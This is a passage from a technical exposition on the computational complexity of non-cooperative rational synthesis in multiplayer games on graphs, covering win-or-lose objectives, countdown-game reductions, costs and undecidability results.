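| neither set | Either nothing changes, or the automaton guesses a successor from which player i can win. Player i joins W at that successor and D at all the others. |
| W | The automaton picks one successor where player i stays in W. At all the others, player i moves from W to D. |
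| D | Nothing changes. |

No player is ever in both W and D. A player in W stays there whatever the other players do, because its winning strategy works against all of them. If it makes a move outside that strategy, it gives up a certain win and moves from W to D.

The automaton accepts a branch if every player that stays forever in W wins, and if either the system wins or some player in D loses. The condition on W rules out false guesses, because if the automaton wrongly guesses that player i can win from some successor, then on some branch below that successor player i stays in W and loses. For safety objectives, a player must also enter D before it first visits an unsafe vertex, since it can no longer win by deviating after that visit.

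In the three-player arena with the move to v₃ announced, the automaton needs only one guess. At v₂ it guesses that player 2 can win by moving to v₄. Player 2 is then in W on the branch to v₄, where it wins, and in D on the branch to v₅, where it loses. Both branches satisfy the condition, and so does the branch to v₃, because the system wins there. If the system announces the move to v₂, no guess can satisfy the condition on the branch v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅, because the system loses there and no environment player loses.

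The automaton accepts exactly the trees of strategies that solve the problem. It therefore describes all the solutions, including those that need unlimited memory. A designer with further requirements could combine it with another automaton that checks them.

### Why polynomial space is enough

A zero-sum game between two players, usually called Eve and Adam, can again determine whether the automaton accepts any tree. Eve chooses the system's moves and makes the automaton's guesses, while Adam chooses the environment players' moves. Eve wins if the resulting branch satisfies the acceptance condition. She has a winning strategy exactly when the automaton accepts some tree, that is, when the synthesis problem has a solution.

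With t environment players there are 3ᵗ possible combinations of W and D, so this game can be exponentially larger than the arena. In a single play, however, the pair (W, D) changes at most 2t times, because a player in neither set can move to W or D, a player in W can move to D, and no player moves back.

For reachability, the game also records the set P of players, including the system, that have already reached their targets. This set can only grow, so it changes at most t + 1 times. Along any play, the triple (W, D, P) takes at most 3t + 2 different values, so the play visits at most (3t + 2)|V| different positions before one repeats. For the three-player arena, with two environment players and six vertices, this bound is 48. With costs, the game would also have to record amounts that can grow without limit, so this counting argument would not work.

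The game can stop at the first repetition. The three sets are constant on the loop because they can never return to an earlier value. Eve wins if every player in W is also in P and either the system is in P or some player in D is not in P.

Stopping early does not change the winner. Whoever wins the infinite game has a memoryless winning strategy. The opponent could repeat forever any loop that arises against this strategy, so every such loop must be good for the winner.

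An algorithm can solve the shortened game by trying all moves one after another and storing only the current play. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial space.

The game also bounds the memory the system needs. Eve has a memoryless winning strategy whenever she can win, so every solvable instance has a solution that stores only the current W, D and P. These sets have at most 3ᵗ · 2ᵗ⁺¹ combinations, which is 72 for two environment players.

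### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

A quantified Boolean formula states that a logical formula holds for some or for every value of each of its variables, in a given order. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Condurache and colleagues turn each formula into an arena in which the system has a solution exactly when the formula is true.

Consider the statement that for every x there is a y such that

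(x or y) and (not x or not y).

It is true, because y can always take the opposite value to x. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a y such that, for every x, the formula holds", which is false.

In the arena for the true version, environment player B chooses the value of x and the system chooses the value of y. A separate environment player also owns the vertex for each of the four possible assignments, such as X₁ for x = 1 and Y₀ for y = 0.

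| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| x (start) | B | x = 1, x = 0 |
| x = 1, x = 0 | X₁, X₀ | exit, y |
| y | system | y = 1, y = 0 |
| y = 1, y = 0 | Y₁, Y₀ | exit, z |
| z | B | clause 1, clause 2 |
| clause 1 | system | end "x", end "y" |
| clause 2 | system | end "not x", end "not y" |

The exit and the four end vertices each have a single edge, back to themselves. Everybody wins at the exit. At an end vertex, everybody wins except the system and the player whose assignment makes the vertex's literal true. At the end "x", for example, the system and X₁ lose.

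The system therefore loses whenever the play reaches a clause. It can still solve the problem if every such play has a good deviation point. It announces that it will always choose the opposite value to x and, in the clause B picks, go to a literal that is true under the chosen values.

| B chooses | System chooses | B's clause | System goes to | Player that could have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
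| x = 1 | y = 0 | 1 | "x" | X₁ |
| x = 1 | y = 0 | 2 | "not y" | Y₀ |
| x = 0 | y = 1 | 1 | "y" | Y₁ |
| x = 0 | y = 1 | 2 | "not x" | X₀ |

In each row, the player in the last column loses, but could have won by taking the exit when the token reached that player's vertex. So none of these plays is an equilibrium outcome. Every equilibrium ends at the exit, where the system wins.

In the arena for the false version, the system has to choose y before B chooses x. If the system chooses y = 1, B can choose x = 1 and clause 2, in which both literals are now false. The system can then go to "not x", where X₀ loses, or to "not y", where Y₀ loses. Neither X₀ nor Y₀ ever had the token, so neither could have left the play. The play is therefore an equilibrium outcome in which the system loses. If the system chooses y = 0, B can do the same with x = 0 and clause 1.

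The same argument works for any formula. B wins on every play, so it has no reason to prefer one move over another, and the system's guarantee has to hold even when B makes the moves that are worst for the system.

Every play in these arenas ends in a loop at a single vertex, so it makes no difference whether a player wants to reach certain vertices, visit them infinitely often, or avoid all others. The reduction therefore works for all the objectives in the next table. It uses 2m + 1 environment players for a formula with m variables, so it does not prove hardness for a fixed number of players.

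### Other win-or-lose objectives

Condurache and colleagues classify eight kinds of objectives. A parity objective assigns a number to every vertex. Streett and Rabin objectives use a list of pairs (L, R) of vertex sets.

| Objective | A player wins if | Any number of players | Fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | the play never leaves a given set | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
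| Reachability | the play visits a given set | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Büchi | it visits a given set infinitely often | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Co-Büchi | it visits a given set only finitely often | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Parity | the smallest number seen infinitely often is even | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Streett | for every pair, if it visits L infinitely often, it also visits R infinitely often | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
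| Rabin | for some pair, it visits L infinitely often and R only finitely often | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| Muller | the set of vertices it visits infinitely often satisfies a given formula | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |

The polynomial-time results follow from the size of Eve and Adam's game. For reachability with two environment players, the game has at most 72 positions per vertex of the arena, not counting Adam's intermediate positions. An algorithm can therefore write out the whole game and solve it by standard methods.

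Parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives depend on which vertices recur, and the sets W, D and P don't record this. Condurache and colleagues add a list of all vertices in the order of their last visits. Whenever the play visits a vertex, that vertex moves to the end of the list, and the game stores the position it came from. Suppose the vertices are a, b and c, and the play eventually alternates between a and b. The list then alternates between c a b and c b a, and the vertex that moves always comes from position 2. The part of the list from position 2 onwards contains exactly the vertices that recur.

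A play can go through exponentially many lists before a position repeats, so stopping at the first repetition no longer gives polynomial space. The enlarged game is an ordinary zero-sum parity game with only polynomially many different numbers, so an algorithm can solve it in exponential time. This leaves a gap between PSPACE and EXPTIME for an unlimited number of players.

For a fixed number of players, rational synthesis can be harder than synthesis against a hostile environment. Non-cooperative synthesis with parity objectives is NP-hard with three players and coNP-hard with four, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, while many researchers expect zero-sum parity games to have one. Zero-sum Rabin games are NP-complete, but non-cooperative synthesis with Rabin objectives is PSPACE-complete with a single environment player. The extra difficulty arises because Eve's winning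 condition combines several players' objectives, and a combination of parity conditions is harder to handle than a single one.

Cooperation also makes a large difference for some objectives. With Büchi objectives, cooperative synthesis takes polynomial time even when the number of players is unlimited.

The gap for parity objectives was still open in December 2024. For a fixed number of players, *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the same bounds as the 2016 paper.

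### Simultaneous moves

In a concurrent game, all players choose an action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the next vertex. Whether a player can gain by deviating may then depend on what the others are doing at that very moment. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, adapt Eve and Adam's game to this setting. They keep the sets W and D but split every round into four moves:

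1. Eve chooses an action for the system and for each player in W.
2. Adam proposes an action for every environment player.
3. Eve may name a better action for any player that is in neither set.
4. Adam decides which actions the environment players actually take.

If Adam keeps to his proposal, the players for which Eve named a different action join D. If he switches only one player to the action Eve named, that player joins W, and Eve then has to show that the player can win from there. A player in W moves to D if it takes a different action from the one Eve chose.

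The order of the moves follows from the definition of an equilibrium. When a player considers deviating, the other players' strategies are fixed, so Eve may see their actions before she names a better action for that player. A player in W has to win whatever the others do, so Eve must choose that player's action before she sees the others' actions.

The sets still change only a few times along a play, and the complexity is the same as when players take turns. The problem is PSPACE-complete for safety, reachability, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives and in EXPTIME for Muller objectives. With a fixed number of players, it takes polynomial time for the four simpler objectives and polynomial space for Muller. The bounds for a fixed number of players assume that the input lists the result of every combination of actions.

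When players move simultaneously, an equilibrium may again fail to exist. Suppose two environment players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match while player 2 wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser could have won by choosing the other side, so there is no equilibrium. A system that leads them into this game counts as a solution to the synthesis problem even if it never reaches its own target, because there is no equilibrium in which it fails. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard call this forcing anarchy. They suggest requiring at least one equilibrium response, or allowing only games in which at most one environment player has a real choice at each vertex.

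If players may toss coins, the game of heads and tails does have an equilibrium, in which both players choose each side half the time. But randomised strategies make synthesis more complicated. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) considers games that may also contain chance events. For Muller objectives and strategies whose probabilities depend only on the current vertex, its algorithm takes triple-exponential time. If strategies can instead depend on a number of recent vertices at most proportional to the size of the game, exponential time is enough.

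### Objectives in temporal logic

In linear temporal logic, a short formula can express a complicated requirement. The usual complexity class here is 2EXPTIME, which contains the problems solvable in time 2^(2^m), where m is a polynomial in the input size. For 3EXPTIME, the bound is 2^(2^(2^m)). When m = 5, the first bound is about four billion, and the second is a number with more than a billion digits.

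Fisman and colleagues showed that the cooperative problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. In 2014, Kupferman and colleagues stated the same for the non-cooperative problem, which would make it no harder than ordinary synthesis. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, later found that the 2014 algorithm takes triple-exponential time. They gave a new algorithm that takes double-exponential time for both turn-based and concurrent games, so the result stated in 2014 is correct.

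The 2014 algorithm translates the problem into Strategy Logic, whose formulas can quantify over strategies. The resulting formula is true if there is a system strategy such that, for all responses, either the system wins or there is a better strategy for some environment player. This formula switches from "there is" to "for all" and back. The cooperative version switches only once, and each switch can add another exponential to the complexity of this kind of algorithm.

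Kupferman and Shenwald avoid the last switch by writing the better strategies into the tree. For every branch on which the system loses, extra labels record which losing player should have deviated, where, and which moves would then have made it win. The automaton then only has to check the strategy in the labels instead of searching for one.

The algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the arena and double-exponential in the length of each player's formula, so a large arena may be manageable if the formulas are short. The problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even with one environment player and one of the two formulas fixed. When only the system's formula varies, we can prove hardness by making the environment player's objective always true. Every response is then an equilibrium response, so the system has to win against all behaviour. Cooperative synthesis takes time only single-exponential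 in the system's formula.

In concurrent games, the labels need more information. In Kupferman and Shenwald's model, strategies depend only on the vertices visited so far, and several combinations of actions may lead to the same next vertex. Ruling out a play may require different deviating players for different combinations. Listing a deviator for every combination in a single label would require exponentially many labels, so the algorithm spreads this information over a chain of extra nodes. Kupferman and Shenwald also require at least one equilibrium response to exist, which rules out solutions by anarchy.

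In a mixed version of the problem, the system can suggest strategies to some environment players but not to others. This version is no harder than the non-cooperative problem. The 2024 journal version of *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* also includes hostile players in the general definition. A hostile player can be treated as an ordinary environment player whose objective is to make the system's formula false.

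## Several environment players with costs: EXPTIME-hard and still open

With two environment players and costs, non-cooperative synthesis is EXPTIME-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance. The problem is easier with only one environment player, or with players who only win or lose.

| Environment | Win-or-lose reachability | Reachability with costs |
|---|---|---|
| one player | polynomial time | NP-complete |
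| two players | polynomial time | EXPTIME-hard, decidability open |
| any number of players | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard, decidability open |

Bruyère and colleagues prove EXPTIME-hardness by reducing from countdown games, in which one player tries to make a counter reach exactly a given number.

### Countdown games

A countdown game takes place on a graph whose edges carry positive whole numbers, called durations. The counter starts at 0. In each round, the first player picks a duration available at the current state, and the second player picks which of the edges with that duration to follow. The counter then increases by that duration. The first player wins if the counter hits a given number c exactly, and loses if it jumps over c. In the reduction, the system is the first player and environment player 1 is the second.

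Here is a small game with c = 5:

| State | Duration | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | 2 | a or b |
| a | 3 | a |
| b | 4 | b |

The system has to begin with duration 2. If player 1 then moves to a, the next duration takes the counter to 5 and the system wins. If player 1 moves to b, the counter goes from 2 to 6 and the system loses, so player 1 can win this game. If b also had a self-loop of duration 1, the system could use it three times and win on both routes.

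An algorithm can solve any countdown game by working backwards from c through all pairs of a state and a counter value. There are about c such pairs per state, which is exponential in the number of digits of c. *Model Checking Probabilistic Timed Automata with One or Two Clocks* (Jurdzinski, Laroussinie and Sproston, 2008) introduced these games and proved that deciding the winner is EXPTIME-complete.

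Their hardness proof simulates a Turing machine with a fixed-length tape, where two players take turns choosing the machine's next step. The counter, which runs down to zero in their version, stores the whole tape as one large number with one digit per cell. Each step changes only a few neighbouring cells, so it corresponds to adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The game must also prevent the first player from choosing steps that do not fit the tape. Before each step, this player declares where the machine's head is and what the three cells around it contain, and the opponent may challenge one of the three. The first player must then bring the counter to exactly zero by subtracting one digit for each position. The player may choose every digit freely except the challenged one, which must match the declaration.

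Suppose the tape holds 472 in ordinary decimal digits and the first player has correctly declared that the middle digit is 7. It can then subtract 2, 70 and 400. If it had declared a 6, it would have to subtract 60, and no choice of the other two digits removes the remaining 412. (The full construction adds a large constant to the durations so that they are all positive.)

### Turning the counter into costs

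The arena for the reduction contains the countdown game and three extra vertices, v₀, D and E. Play starts at v₀. The three players have different roles:

- **The system** picks the durations. When it picks d at state s, the token moves to a vertex (s, d).
- **Player 1** owns the vertices (s, d). It either picks the next state, as in the countdown game, or leaves for E.
- **Player 2** owns v₀ and chooses only once, between D and the countdown game.

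D and E are targets of both the system and player 2, and each has a self-loop as its only outgoing edge. Player 1's targets include v₀, so player 1's cost is 0 on every play. The threshold is 2c, and the weights are as follows.

| Edge | Weight for the system | Weight for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ to D | 2c | 2c |
| v₀ to s₀ | 0 | 0 |
| s to (s, d) | 0 | 0 |
| (s, d) to the next state | 2d | 2d |
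| (s, d) to E | 2d | 1 |

As long as nobody leaves, the system and player 2 have each accumulated a cost of twice the counter. Suppose the counter is k, the system picks d, and player 1 leaves immediately. The system's final cost is 2k + 2d, because the exit adds the cost of the duration it just picked. Player 2's final cost is only 2k + 1.

For the example with c = 5, the threshold is 10 and the plays have these costs:

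| Play | Counter before the exit | System's cost | Player 2's cost | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight to D | – | 10 | 10 | yes |
| exit during the first duration, 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| to a, exit during duration 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | yes |
| to a, exit one round later | 5 | 16 | 11 | no |
| to b, exit during duration 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 | yes |
| no exit | – | ∞ | ∞ | no |

If player 1 could only move to a, the system would meet its threshold. The exit during duration 3 costs the system exactly 10. Every later exit costs the system more than 10, but it also costs player 2 at least 11, and player 2 would rather go to D, where its cost is 10.

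This fails because of the route through b. An exit during duration 4 costs the system 12 but player 2 only 5, so player 2 has no reason to go to D instead. Player 1's cost is 0 whatever it does. The play is therefore an equilibrium outcome above the threshold.

### Why the reduction is correct

Every system strategy in the arena is also a strategy in the countdown game. Bruyère and colleagues show that such a strategy solves the synthesis problem exactly when it wins the countdown game.

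Suppose first that the strategy wins the countdown game. The play to D costs the system 2c, which meets the threshold. A play that stays in the countdown part forever gives player 2 infinite cost, so it is not an equilibrium outcome. This leaves the plays that end at E. Suppose player 1 leaves when the counter is k and the system has just picked d:

- If k + d ≤ c, the system's cost is at most 2c.
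- If k + d > c, then k must be at least c. Otherwise player 1 could have stayed and the counter would have jumped over c, which cannot happen under a winning strategy. Player 2's cost is therefore at least 2c + 1, and it would gain by going to D.

So the system's cost is at most 2c in every equilibrium.

If the strategy does not win, player 1 can bring about a round in which the counter k is below c and the system picks a duration d that takes the counter above c. If player 1 leaves for E in that round, the system's cost is 2k + 2d, which is more than 2c, and player 2's cost is 2k + 1, which is less than 2c. Neither environment player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which the system misses its threshold.

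The extra 1 on the exit is necessary. Without it, leaving when the counter is exactly c would cost player 2 the same as D, so leaving would be an equilibrium outcome and the system would fail even with a winning strategy.

Doubling the weights ensures that the extra 1 never makes player 2 indifferent between D and an exit. An exit costs player 2 at most 2c − 1 before the counter reaches c and at least 2c + 1 from then on. The proof would also work with undoubled weights. An exit at c − 1 would then tie with D, but a tie is still an equilibrium outcome, which is what the second half of the proof needs.

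### Why it takes two environment players

The problem would be easy with either environment player alone. If player 1 were the whole environment and play started at s₀, every play would be an equilibrium outcome, so the system would have to meet its threshold in the worst case. This can be checked in polynomial time. Here the answer would always be "no", because player 1 could stay in the countdown part forever.

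Suppose a single environment player made all the choices of players 1 and 2 and had player 2's costs. It would enter the countdown part and leave during the first duration, for a cost of 1. The system would only have to choose a first duration of at most c, and the rest of the countdown would not matter.

The problem becomes hard because player 1 steers the play and has no costs, while player 2 has costs but chooses only at the start. Player 1 may therefore take whichever route is worst for the system, like player B in the PSPACE-hardness proof for win-or-lose objectives. The only limit on the damage is that player 2 prefers D to any play that costs it more than 2c.

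Like the subset-sum reduction for one environment player, the hardness proof relies on large numbers. If c is bounded by a fixed power of the number of states, the backward computation solves the countdown game in polynomial time. But if c can have as many digits as the input allows, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for synthesis with two environment players.

Solutions can also need far more memory than with one environment player, where 2|V| + 1 states are always enough. Consider a countdown game with two phases. In the first, player 1 decides whether the system has to use duration 1 or 2, then 2 or 4, then 4 or 8, and so on for n pairs. In the second, the system chooses from the same pairs. Let c be a value that the system hits only by making the opposite choice from player 1 in every pair.

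For n = 3, the pairs add up to 3 + 6 + 12 = 21. Player 1 makes each of the three choices by picking an edge after a round of duration 1, so c = 21 + 3 = 24. If player 1 picks 1, 4 and 4, the system has to pick 2, 2 and 8, because no other combination gives the remaining 12. The system therefore has to remember all of player 1's choices, which takes at least 2ⁿ memory states. With n = 20, the synthesis arena has fewer than 200 vertices, but every solution needs more than a million memory states.

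### What a general algorithm would have to compare

EXPTIME-hardness is only a lower bound. Bruyère and colleagues leave open whether the problem is decidable for two or more environment players. The current version of their paper, which includes the corrected result for one environment player, still lists the upper bound as unknown. No later paper appears to have settled the question by December 2026.

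The synthesis problem is decidable on the arenas in the hardness proof, because it has the same answer there as the countdown game. Player 2's alternative, D, costs it 2c whatever strategy the system announces, so an algorithm never has to count beyond a number it can read from the input. In general, however, the cost of an alternative depends on the announced strategy.

The earlier criterion based on good deviation points extends to costs. An announced strategy is a solution if and only if, on every play that costs the system more than c, some environment player could have guaranteed itself a lower total cost from some earlier history. Checking this requires comparing the player's cost on one branch with a guarantee that depends on the whole tree of plays continuing from that history.

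When players only win or lose, the tree automaton of Condurache and colleagues only has to record, for this comparison, which environment players can still force a win and which have passed up the chance. With costs, it would have to record the lowest cost each player could have guaranteed. Bruyère and colleagues point out that these numbers have no upper limit and change with the strategy the algorithm is trying to construct, so they do not fit into a finite set of states.

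The difficulty appears in a small arena where an environment player chooses between two system vertices, a and b. At each vertex, the system can loop any number of times before moving to the environment player's target, and each lap adds 1 to that player's cost. If the system announces x laps at a and y laps at b, the environment player prefers a exactly when x < y.

A tree automaton reads the two branches separately. It can guess at the start that x is smaller than y, but to check the guess it has to count the laps on both branches. It has finitely many states, so it cannot distinguish all lap counts. This problem arises even with small weights, since every lap here costs only 1.

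In this arena the system never needs large numbers, because x = 0 and y = 1 already make the environment player prefer a. If every arena had a bound on the numbers needed that could be computed from the input, the automaton would only have to count up to that bound, and the problem would be decidable. Nobody has proved that such a bound exists or found arenas that rule it out.

For one environment player, removing cycles from the cheapest play gives such a bound. Lowering the player's cost on this play does no harm because it only makes the other plays less attractive. With several environment players, the system may rely on a play having a high cost. In the countdown arena with c = 5, for example, an exit after the counter has reached 5 is harmless only because it costs player 2 at least 11. Removing a cycle from such a play could bring this cost below 10 and turn the play into an equilibrium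 outcome. A proof would have to shorten the whole tree of plays without reversing any cost comparison that the system relies on.

### Automata that compare subtrees

One could try letting the automaton compare different parts of the tree. Bruyère and colleagues warn that this generally makes it undecidable whether the automaton accepts at least one tree, although the question remains decidable for some restricted kinds of comparison.

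The boundary between the two cases is narrow. *Decidable Classes of Tree Automata Mixing Local and Global Constraints* (2013) studies automata that can limit how often a state occurs, for example to at most five times. It is decidable whether such an automaton accepts any tree, but the problem becomes undecidable if the automaton can also require two states to occur equally often. The limit compares a count with a fixed number, as the countdown arena does with 2c, while the equality requirement compares two counts that can both grow without bound, like the laps at a and b.

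Automata can also compare subtrees instead of counting states. *The Emptiness Problem for Tree Automata with at Least One Disequality Constraint* (Héam, Hugot and Kouchnarenko, 2014) discusses automata that can require certain subtrees to be equal or different. It is decidable whether such an automaton accepts at least one tree, but not whether it accepts every tree. These results don't transfer directly to synthesis because the automata read finite trees, while the tree of a system strategy is infinite.

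A variant of countdown games also shows that unbounded numbers can make a problem harder without making it undecidable. In this variant, one player may first set the counter to any value, with no bound given in the input. The game is EXPSPACE-complete, according to *EXPSPACE-hardness of behavioural equivalences of succinct one-counter nets* (2018). EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory and contains EXPTIME.

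### An obstacle to a method is not a proof of undecidability

The difficulty with tree automata shows only that one method does not extend directly to costs. The same difficulty already arises with a single environment player, as in the arena with laps at a and b, but the problem for that case is still in NP. An algorithm for several players might also avoid the comparisons or bound them.

Other methods exist for objectives without costs. Bruyère and colleagues, in their work on subgame perfect equilibria, a stricter notion of equilibrium, translate non-cooperative synthesis for parity objectives into a three-player game with imperfect information. Parity objectives have no running totals to compare.

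No general algorithm is known, but the earlier methods settle many instances. The answer is "no" if cooperative synthesis has no solution for the threshold, and "yes" if the system wins the zero-sum game based on coalition values. Coalition values do not depend on the announcement, so an algorithm can solve this game by counting only up to fixed numbers. If neither test settles an instance, the only remaining method is the search through finite-state machines, which may never end.

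### A related problem that is undecidable

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* proves undecidability for a more general class of games, in which a finite automaton reads two plays side by side and determines whether a player prefers one to the other. The proof uses an infinite version of Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can decide. The input is a finite set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, and the question is whether some infinite sequence of tiles gives the same infinite word along the top and the bottom.

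In the corresponding game, the system lays down one tile after another. After each tile, the only environment player can let it continue, or stop it and make it write out the rest of the top or bottom word. The environment player's preferences depend on comparing what the system writes after neighbouring tiles. If all these words fit together, every play has another play that the environment player prefers, so there is no equilibrium response. Every play is also unacceptable to the system, so an announcement is a solution only if it leaves the environment player without an equilibrium response. This is possible exactly when the tiles have a solution.

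This argument does not carry over to reachability costs. An environment player with such a cost compares plays by a single number each rather than letter by letter. Also, when weights are non-negative, an equilibrium response always exists, so the system cannot succeed by preventing one. The general class includes reachability games in which every edge costs 1, but for these games the problem with one environment player is in NP. So the undecidability of the general class leaves open the question for two environment players with reachability costs.

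## Changes to the problem that make it decidable or undecidable

Nobody knows whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable when two or more environment players minimise non-negative costs. Bruyère and colleagues prove that it becomes decidable if each environment player only wants to keep its cost below a fixed bound, and undecidable if weights can be negative. The problem is also undecidable when automata describe the players' preferences.

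### Environment players with a fixed bound

In the first variant, each environment player i wants its cost to be below a bound dᵢ, and is indifferent among plays that meet the bound and among plays that miss it. The literature calls such aims satisficing. The system must still keep its own cost at most c in every equilibrium response.

The change can leave the system worse off. Suppose every weight is 1 in the three-player arena from the earlier sections, and the system announces the move from v₁ to v₃. If both bounds are 3, the only equilibrium outcome is v₀ v₁ v₃, which costs the system 2, as before. If player 2's bound is lowered to 2, player 2 can still reach v₄ from v₂ at a cost of 2, but this is not below its bound, so it has no reason to choose v₄ over v₅. The play v₀ v₂ v₅ is then an equilibrium outcome, and in it the system never reaches its target. This play is also an equilibrium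 outcome if the system announces the move from v₁ to v₂, so no threshold is achievable.

Every equilibrium among minimising players is also an equilibrium among players with bounds, because a player who cannot lower its cost by switching strategies cannot bring that cost below a bound it currently misses. A strategy that solves the bounded version for some choice of bounds therefore also solves the original problem with the same c.

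### The extended arena

Bounded aims are easier to handle because an algorithm can stop counting at the bound. Bruyère and colleagues turn the game into one with win-or-lose objectives by storing the costs in the vertices. A vertex of their extended arena has the form

(v, c₀, c₁, …, cₜ, F),

where v is a vertex of the original arena, cᵢ is the cost that player i has accumulated so far, and F is the set of players that have already reached their targets. Each counter has a cap Bᵢ, which is c for the system and dᵢ for environment player i. When the token moves along an edge, the counters change as follows:

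- If player i is already in F, its counter stays the same.
- Otherwise the weight of the edge is added to cᵢ. If the sum is above Bᵢ, the counter jumps to ∞ and stays there.
- Every player whose target contains the new vertex joins F.

Each counter can take the values 0, 1, …, Bᵢ and ∞, so the number of vertices is

|V| · 2ᵗ⁺¹ · (B₀ + 2)(B₁ + 2) ⋯ (Bₜ + 2).

In the example with c = 2 and both bounds equal to 3, this gives 6 · 8 · 4 · 5 · 5 = 4,800 vertices, but the token can reach only 14 of them from the start. The play v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ leads to (v₅, ∞, 3, 1, {1, 2}). Player 2 has met its bound, with a cost of 1. Player 1 has reached a target, but its cost of 3 is not below its bound. The system's counter has passed 2, so the system can no longer meet its threshold.

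Each play, strategy and deviation in the original arena corresponds to exactly one in the extended arena. There, environment player i aims to reach a vertex where player i is in F and its counter is below dᵢ. The system has to reach a vertex where the system is in F and its counter is at most c. If dᵢ is infinite, player i only has to reach its target, so being in F is enough and the cap on its counter can be 0.

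The tree automaton of Condurache and colleagues can solve this win-or-lose game. Its guesses about who can win multiply the number of states by at most 3ᵗ. An algorithm can decide, in time polynomial in the size of such an automaton, whether it accepts at least one tree.

Binary notation makes the extended arena exponentially larger than the input. If c and both bounds were one million, it would have about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ vertices. The algorithm therefore takes exponential time, so the bounded version is in EXPTIME for any number of environment players. The polynomial-space method for ordinary win-or-lose games doesn't help here, because it follows plays whose length is proportional to the number of vertices. For a fixed number of players and small bounds, however, the extended arena has polynomial size and the algorithm takes polynomial time.

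### Hard already with one environment player

The bounded version is EXPTIME-hard even with a single environment player, so it is EXPTIME-complete. The current version of the paper by Bruyère and colleagues has a new proof of this lower bound. It reuses the countdown arena from the reduction for two minimising players, but one environment player now makes the choices of both. This player has player 2's costs and wants to keep its total cost below 2c + 1.

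The earlier example had a countdown value of 5 and a threshold of 10 for the system. The environment player's bound is therefore 11.

| Play | System's cost | Environment player's cost | Equilibrium outcome if it minimises? | Equilibrium outcome with bound 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight to D | 10 | 10 | no | yes |
| exit during the first duration | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| to a, exit during duration 3 | 10 | 5 | no | yes |
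| to a, exit one round later | 16 | 11 | no | no |
| to b, exit during duration 4 | 12 | 5 | no | yes |
| no exit | ∞ | ∞ | no | no |

A minimising player leaves immediately, and the system's cost is 4. A player with bound 11 may equally go to b and leave there, which costs the system 12. In general, the environment player can always meet its bound by going to D, so the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the plays that cost it at most 2c. As in the original reduction, the system meets its threshold on all of these plays exactly when its strategy wins the countdown game.

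Synthesis against one minimising player is in NP, but the problem is harder when the player has the simpler aim of meeting a fixed cost bound. With a minimising player, the system's choice of strategy determines the bound. If the lowest cost available to the player under the announced strategy is d, the player behaves exactly like one with bound d + 1. The original problem with one environment player therefore has a solution if and only if the bounded version has a solution for at least one bound.

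The system can thus look for a convenient bound, such as 2 in the countdown arena, where only the immediate exit costs the environment player less than 2. The NP procedure guesses a history that fixes such a bound, and the remaining checks are easy. In the bounded version, the input may fix a bound that the environment player can meet even after going deep into the countdown game. The system then has to be ready for everything that can happen there.

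### Negative weights and missing equilibria

Negative weights can leave the environment without any equilibrium response, as in the earlier example of a player with a loop of weight −1. If this player is the only one in the environment and the system can never reach its own target, every strategy of the system still counts as a solution for every threshold.

Requiring a solution to have at least one equilibrium response would not make the problem decidable, because the undecidability proof works even when an equilibrium response always exists.

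The proof by Bruyère and colleagues starts from a multidimensional shortest-path game between two opponents, Eve and Adam. Every edge carries several whole numbers, each of which is added to a separate total. Eve wants to reach a target with every total at or below zero, and Adam wants to prevent this. *Games on Graphs* proves that no algorithm can decide which of them wins. This proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs with a finite number of states and two counters. Each step either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it is not. The result of the test determines the next state. Brice notes that a two-counter machine has exactly one run, but that it is undecidable whether this run halts.

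The following construction shows how a shortest-path game can simulate such a machine. It uses four totals, which hold the first counter, its negative, the second counter and its negative. Eve carries out the program and announces the result of each test. Adam can either accept her announcement or challenge it. A challenge takes the token to a vertex where Eve can loop to lower some of the totals before she moves to the target:

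| Eve's announcement about the first counter | Totals she can lower by looping | Weight on the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| it is zero | all but the first | none |
| it is not zero | all but the second | 1 on the second total |

Suppose the first counter is 3 and the second is 1, so the totals are 3, −3, 1 and −1. If Eve announces that the first counter is zero, Adam challenges her. One lap brings the third total down to 0, but she cannot lower the first total from 3, so she loses. If she announces that the first counter is nonzero when it is zero, the second total ends at 1 and she also loses. Eve survives any challenge to an honest announcement. Tests of the second counter work the same way.

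Eve has a winning strategy exactly when the program halts. If it halts, she reaches a vertex where she can lower all four totals as far as necessary and then move to the target. If it never halts, Adam wins by accepting every honest announcement, because the token then never reaches the target.

### From the shortest-path game to synthesis

Bruyère and colleagues turn such a game into a synthesis problem with these players:

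- **The system** makes Adam's moves.
- **One environment player** makes Eve's moves. Its cost is 0 on every play, so it never has a reason to deviate.
- **The gatekeepers** are further environment players, one for each total. Before the game begins, each of them in turn can send the token to an exit D or let it pass.

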